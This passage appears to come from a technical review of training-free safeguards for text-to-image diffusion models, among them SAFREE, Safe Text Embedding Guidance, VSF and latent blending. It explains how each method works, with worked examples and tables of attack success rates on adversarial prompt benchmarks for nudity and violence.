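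VESFlow is also less convenient than text guidance because an operator needs a new classifier to block each new kind of harm. A classifier trained on nudity, for example, can't remove violence. Choi and Yoon tested only these two harms, and only on FLUX models.

### Models without a separate unguided prediction

Part of the older methods' trouble on FLUX comes from how the model applies guidance, not from the number of steps. FLUX takes the guidance scale as an input and returns a single prediction with the guidance already included, instead of computing $e_0$ and $e_p$ separately. This halves the computation but leaves the sampler without an $e_0$.

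Most safety guidance needs a prediction made without text. A standard negative prompt takes the place of $e_0$, Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts multiples of $e_s - e_0$, and Safe Denoiser corrects the preview made without text. An operator could run FLUX again with an empty prompt, but that takes extra time, and the result would not necessarily be the plain prediction that the formulas require. Choi and Yoon warn that, for this reason, competing methods may not fully match their published performance when used on FLUX. VESFlow avoids the problem because it needs only a classifier and the velocity for the prompt.

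*VSF* still uses a text negative prompt, which it adds to the attention layers with the sign of its values reversed. If the negative prompt is "mustache", parts of the picture that match the word receive the opposite of what it would normally contribute, and other parts receive little. This needs no second prediction and works with one to eight steps. In tests on models including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and a fast version of FLUX, it followed negative prompts better than other few-step methods did. Those tests used ordinary negative prompts, and following these is easier than resisting prompts written to produce nudity.

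## SAFREE and Safe Text Embedding Guidance: changing the prompt's embedding

A safeguard can also change the text embedding, one stage before the attention layers that VSF changes. The sampler still uses the ordinary formula for classifier-free guidance, and only $e_p$ changes, because the network computes it from the new embedding. SAFREE computes this embedding from text alone before denoising begins, while Safe Text Embedding Guidance computes it during denoising from a preview of the image.

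### How SAFREE finds and changes a token

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start from a list of phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". The embeddings of these phrases form the columns of a matrix $C$, and all weighted sums of the columns make up the unsafe subspace. The matrix

$$P_C = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

projects a vector onto that subspace. Multiplying by $I-P_C$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, keeps only the part of the vector that lies outside it.

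To find the tokens responsible, the software leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the others and measures how far this average $\bar p_{\setminus i}$ lies from the subspace:

$$d_i = \lVert (I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\rVert$$

If the average moves away from the subspace when a token is missing, that token was pulling the prompt towards it. The software flags the token if $d_i$ is more than 1% above the mean of the other distances. It then replaces the token's vector $p_i$ with

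$$P_I(I-P_C)\,p_i$$

where $P_I$ projects onto the space spanned by the prompt's own leave-one-out averages. This last projection is there to keep the new vector close to the original prompt. It can also bring back some of the unsafe part, so the result isn't always at right angles to the unsafe subspace, although Yoon and colleagues describe it that way.

Suppose the unsafe subspace is the horizontal axis in two dimensions. A vector's distance from that axis is then the size of its second coordinate, and the projection sets its first coordinate to zero.

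| Token | Vector | Distance without this token | Flagged above | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nude | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.404 | (0, 0.1) |
| woman | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.45 | 0.530 | unchanged |
| beach | (0, 0.8) | 0.35 | 0.581 | unchanged |

Without "nude", the average of the other two vectors is (0.15, 0.70), well away from the axis, so the software flags "nude" and removes nearly all of its vector. ($P_I$ has no effect here, because the averages already span the whole plane.)

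The test compares each token only with the other tokens in the same prompt, so the software flags a token that stands out by more than 1% even if the prompt is harmless. It flags none if every token is equally close to the subspace. Yoon and colleagues found that harmless COCO captions lie farther from the nudity subspace than Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts do, but the test doesn't use this absolute distance.

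### How many steps use the changed embedding

The changed embedding replaces the original only for the first $n$ denoising steps:

$$n = \text{round}\big(10\cdot\text{sigmoid}(1-\cos(p,\,p_{\text{proj}}))\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the original embedding and $p_{\text{proj}}$ is the embedding with every token projected. A prompt that the projection changes a lot should get more protected steps. As printed, however, the formula hardly adapts at all. A cosine of 0.9 gives 5 steps, a cosine of 0 gives 7, and no prompt can get fewer than 5 or more than 9. (That these are the first steps is an inference from the paper's notation, which numbers the starting noise 0.)

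SAFREE also works in the latent. It compares the network's features for the original and changed embeddings, and weakens some of the broad patterns in the features for the changed one. The paper's formula weakens the patterns that became stronger with the changed embedding, but its text describes weakening those that became weaker, so anyone rebuilding the method would have to check the code.

Projection accounts for most of the reduction in successful attacks. On P4D's adversarial prompts for nudity, projection alone cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 41.7%. Limiting the number of steps raised the rate to 46.1% but slightly improved the images, and the full method lowered it to 38.4%.

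### SAFREE's results

The next table gives the main results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is a percentage, and FID compares each method's images for harmless captions with those from the unprotected model. MACE fine-tunes the model's weights.

| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 98.7 | 83.1 | 95.7 | 69.7 | – | 31.3 |
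| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 93.4 | 64.6 | 94.2 | 64.8 | 31.47 | 31.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 74.2 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 47.9 | 50.51 | 28.5 |
| MACE | 14.6 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 52.24 | 29.4 |
| SAFREE | 38.4 | 11.4 | 58.5 | 28.2 | 36.35 | 31.1 |

SAFREE stopped far more attacks than Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting and changed harmless images less. MACE was even safer, but changed harmless images the most. Changing the prompt's embedding didn't save time, since with 100 steps SAFREE took 9.85 seconds per image and Safe Latent Diffusion took 9.82.

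Two teams report different results for SAFREE on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Yoon and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks from 64.6% to 43.0%. Kim and colleagues, testing Safe Denoiser, measured a drop from 30.4% to 27.8%, a difference of two images out of 79. The success rates without SAFREE differ by about a factor of two, so the teams must have used different detector settings or prompts.

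### Steering the embedding by the preview

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, object that SAFREE changes the text without checking what the model is drawing. Their method computes the preview $\hat x$ from the current latent and embedding $c$, gives it a safety score $g$, and moves the embedding in the direction that raises the score fastest:

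$$\hat x = \frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;e(z_t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad c \leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat x)$$

The constant $\rho$ sets the strength of each update. The sampler uses the new embedding for the current denoising step and keeps it for later steps, so the changes add up. It skips the update if the preview already looks safe enough.

The vector for "nude" in the earlier example was (0.9, 0.1). If the gradient for this token is (–0.6, 0.8) and $\rho$ is 0.5, the new vector is (0.6, 0.5). The direction of this move depends on the image and can change at the next step, whereas SAFREE would always move the vector straight towards the vertical axis.

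The updates take place in the middle of the run. With 50 steps and the usual setting, this means steps 5 to 45 according to the paper's text, but steps 10 to 40 according to its pseudo-code. As with VESFlow, the score is least reliable for the blurry early previews, and Na and colleagues show that the error shrinks as the noise decreases.

### The safety function

Unlike Safe Latent Diffusion, Safe Text Embedding Guidance needs an outside model to score the preview. For nudity, Na and colleagues used the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. For violence, they used the negative CLIP score between the preview and the words "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror". An operator can therefore still define a harm in words if CLIP recognises it in an image.

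A score can also serve purposes other than removal. Rewarding images that fit "male nurse" and "female nurse" equally well raised the share of men in pictures of nurses from 0% to 47%, though image quality fell as the correction grew stronger.

The same gradient could move the latent instead of the embedding. Na and colleagues tried this and got an FID of 26.90 on harmless captions, compared with 22.00 for the embedding version and 23.22 for the unprotected model. They explain the difference by working out what a small change to the embedding does to the gradient of the latent's log probability. It adds the term

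$$\nabla_{z_t}\big[\rho\,\nabla_c g\cdot\nabla_c\log P(z_t\mid c)\big]$$

The product in brackets is large when the change that makes the image safer also makes the current latent more probable. The correction therefore favours images that are plausible under the model, while a gradient on the latent follows the classifier even where the classifier is wrong. This holds only for small $\rho$, and the correction doesn't guarantee a safe image.

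### What the gradient costs

To compute the gradient, the software works backwards from the score through the denoising network, keeping the network's intermediate results in memory until it finishes. The table shows the computing resources needed to generate four images at once, and the results on nudity prompts. Similarity is 1 minus the LPIPS distance from the unguided image.

| Method | Seconds | Memory (GB) | Attacks blocked | Similarity |
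|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 15.8 | 8.2 | 8% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.7 | 13.5 | 76% | 0.65 |
| SAFREE | 23.2 | 13.6 | 36% | 0.73 |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance, few updates | 23.9 | 45.4 | 79% | 0.90 |
| The same, half precision | 14.0 | 22.8 | 79% | 0.89 |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance, many updates | 50.8 | 45.4 | 92% | 0.84 |

(The paper labels these versions by their safety threshold, but a higher threshold should mean fewer updates, and the times go up. The labels probably give the share of steps with updates, 15% and 80%.)

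With few updates, the method blocked about as many attacks as Safe Latent Diffusion and changed the images much less. The main obstacle is that it needs more than three times as much memory as the other safeguards. Half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits, halves its memory use but would also reduce that of the other methods.

NudeNet both steered the images and scored them, which favours Safe Text Embedding Guidance. Na and colleagues repeated the evaluation with another classifier and found the same advantage, with some discrepancies. SAFREE's 36% is far below the 89% in its own paper, a gap that Na and colleagues attribute to a harder version of Ring-A-Bell.

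The method also worked against violent prompts on newer models. At the most cautious of three thresholds, the share of attacks blocked rose from 11% to 70% on FLUX and from 4% to 77% on SDXL. On a model that makes an image in four steps, the share rose from 2% to 80%, but similarity fell to 0.48. The method is easier to use on FLUX than Safe Latent Diffusion because it doesn't need a separate $e_0$.

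### Harmless words, unwanted image

Kim and colleagues distinguish three ways a prompt can lead a model to copy a protected work: it can name the work, describe it without naming it, or do neither. SAFREE can handle a name and perhaps a description. In the third case, no token lies close to the unwanted concept, so the projection has little to remove. Kim and colleagues' Barbie prompt, which produced an image in Munch's style, is an example. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that SAFREE fails on much more implicit prompts.

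Adversarial prompts without explicit words cause similar problems. SAFREE let through 58.5% of the MMA-Diffusion attacks, its worst result. But such attacks may matter less on newer models. *InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, tested the same prompts on five current models without a safeguard, and the models produced pornographic images only 1% to 26% of the time.

Safe Text Embedding Guidance can respond in all three cases because it scores the image rather than the prompt, but it is limited to what its safety function can detect. Safe Latent Diffusion falls in between, since it can respond to nudity that the prompt never mentions, but only as far as the image model associates that content with the safety concept.

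### How much of the prompt survives

SAFREE changes only the flagged tokens, which should leave the rest of the request intact. When Yoon and colleagues used it to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o still recognised the style in 35% of the images, compared with 95% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its Medium setting. But SAFREE also changed pictures in other artists' styles more than Safe Latent Diffusion did, with an LPIPS of 0.31 against 0.10.

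Na and colleagues repeated this test and got 0.25 for SAFREE, 0.12 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 0.08 for their own method. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh in 30% of their method's images and 45% of SAFREE's, a difference of only three images out of 20.

Yoon and colleagues tried a cruder option, replacing a flagged token's vector with that of an empty token. This let through 51.2% of the MMA-Diffusion attacks, compared with 59.7% for projection. But projection preserved harmless images slightly better, with an FID of 36.5 rather than 37.6.

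### Combining safeguards

Because SAFREE changes $e_p$, another safeguard can correct $e_0$ or the finished noise prediction in the same step. On Stable Diffusion 3, adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowered the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks from 27.8% to 20.3%, and the controller from *Decoupled Safety Control* lowered it much further.

Combining guidance with changed weights is less reliable. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025) added two safeguards to models that had been fine-tuned with a method called DUO to forget a harmful concept. The table shows the percentage of prompts that gave a safe image.

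| Test and strength of fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, fairly strong | 92.6 | 93.7 | 84.2 |
| Nudity, weakest | 44.2 | 48.4 | 56.8 |
| Violence, strongest | 60.7 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Violence, weakest | 18.7 | 58.0 | 57.3 |

The paper's title is too strong, since both safeguards helped a lot against violence when the fine-tuning was weak. After stronger fine-tuning, they did little or made things worse. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer responding to explicit words like "nudity". For Safe Latent Diffusion, this would make $e_s$ nearly equal to $e_0$, leaving almost no direction to subtract. SAFREE would remove a part of the prompt that already has no effect on the image.

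Their remedy replaces the words with an embedding learned from harmful images, which takes about 15 minutes per model. On the weakest nudity model, this raised the share of safe images to 93.7% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 94.7% with SAFREE, but the images also differed more from the originals.

*InGuard* uses a classifier to sort prompts into unsafe, risky and benign based on their embeddings. It refuses unsafe prompts, leaves benign ones unchanged and shifts the embeddings of risky ones towards a safe subspace. A detector then checks the preview partway through generation and stops the run if it finds a problem. On Alibaba's own test set, 97.9% to 98.8% of outcomes were safe, depending on the model.

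### Blending a safe and an original generation

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, leave both the weights and the prompt's embedding as they are. When a detector flags a prompt, the sampler starts two runs from the same noise, one with the prompt and one with a safe phrase for that category of harm, such as "full clothing" for sexual content. It then mixes the two latents:

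$$z = w\,z_{\text{safe}} + (1-w)\,z_{\text{prompt}}$$

When mixing happens depends on how similar the mixed latent is to the starting noise. In the printed formula, mixing happens while this similarity is at least 0.95, which would be at the start of the run. The description and the tests fit the opposite rule, in which the scene's layout first forms under the prompt and mixing begins once the similarity drops below 0.95. Lower thresholds gave less protection in the tests, which fits this rule because a lower threshold would delay the mixing.

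The table shows the share of I2P images flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and FID for the same prompts.

| Setting | Flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48.9% | 46.5 |
| $w = 0.75$ | 35.5% | 45.0 |
| $w = 0.85$ | 31.9% | 43.4 |
| $w = 0.95$ | 12.8% | 57.1 |

At the highest weight, the result is close to the 13.5% that Vice and colleagues quote for Safe Latent Diffusion at Strong. They used the test set's category labels instead of their detector. The detector picked the right category for only 42% to 56% of I2P prompts, so a system that relied on it would probably do worse. The safe phrase may also replace the requested scene. For shocking images, the phrase is "a beautiful natural scene", and only 2.7% of those images were flagged.

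Vice and colleagues see a trade-off between safety and censorship. Safeguards that filter out culturally relevant content can discriminate against the people who value it, and erasing a concept from a model can damage harmless related concepts. In one of their examples, a model edited to avoid violence could no longer show a chef slicing meat. They prefer an adjustable weight, which lets a provider adapt the safeguard to its users and their culture.

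Their own results show little room for such adjustment. With the two gentler weights, about a third of the images are still unsafe, and with the one that protects well, 95% of the mixture comes from a phrase the user never wrote. Users also have no more say over what the software suppresses than with a fixed safety concept, because the provider sets the weight.
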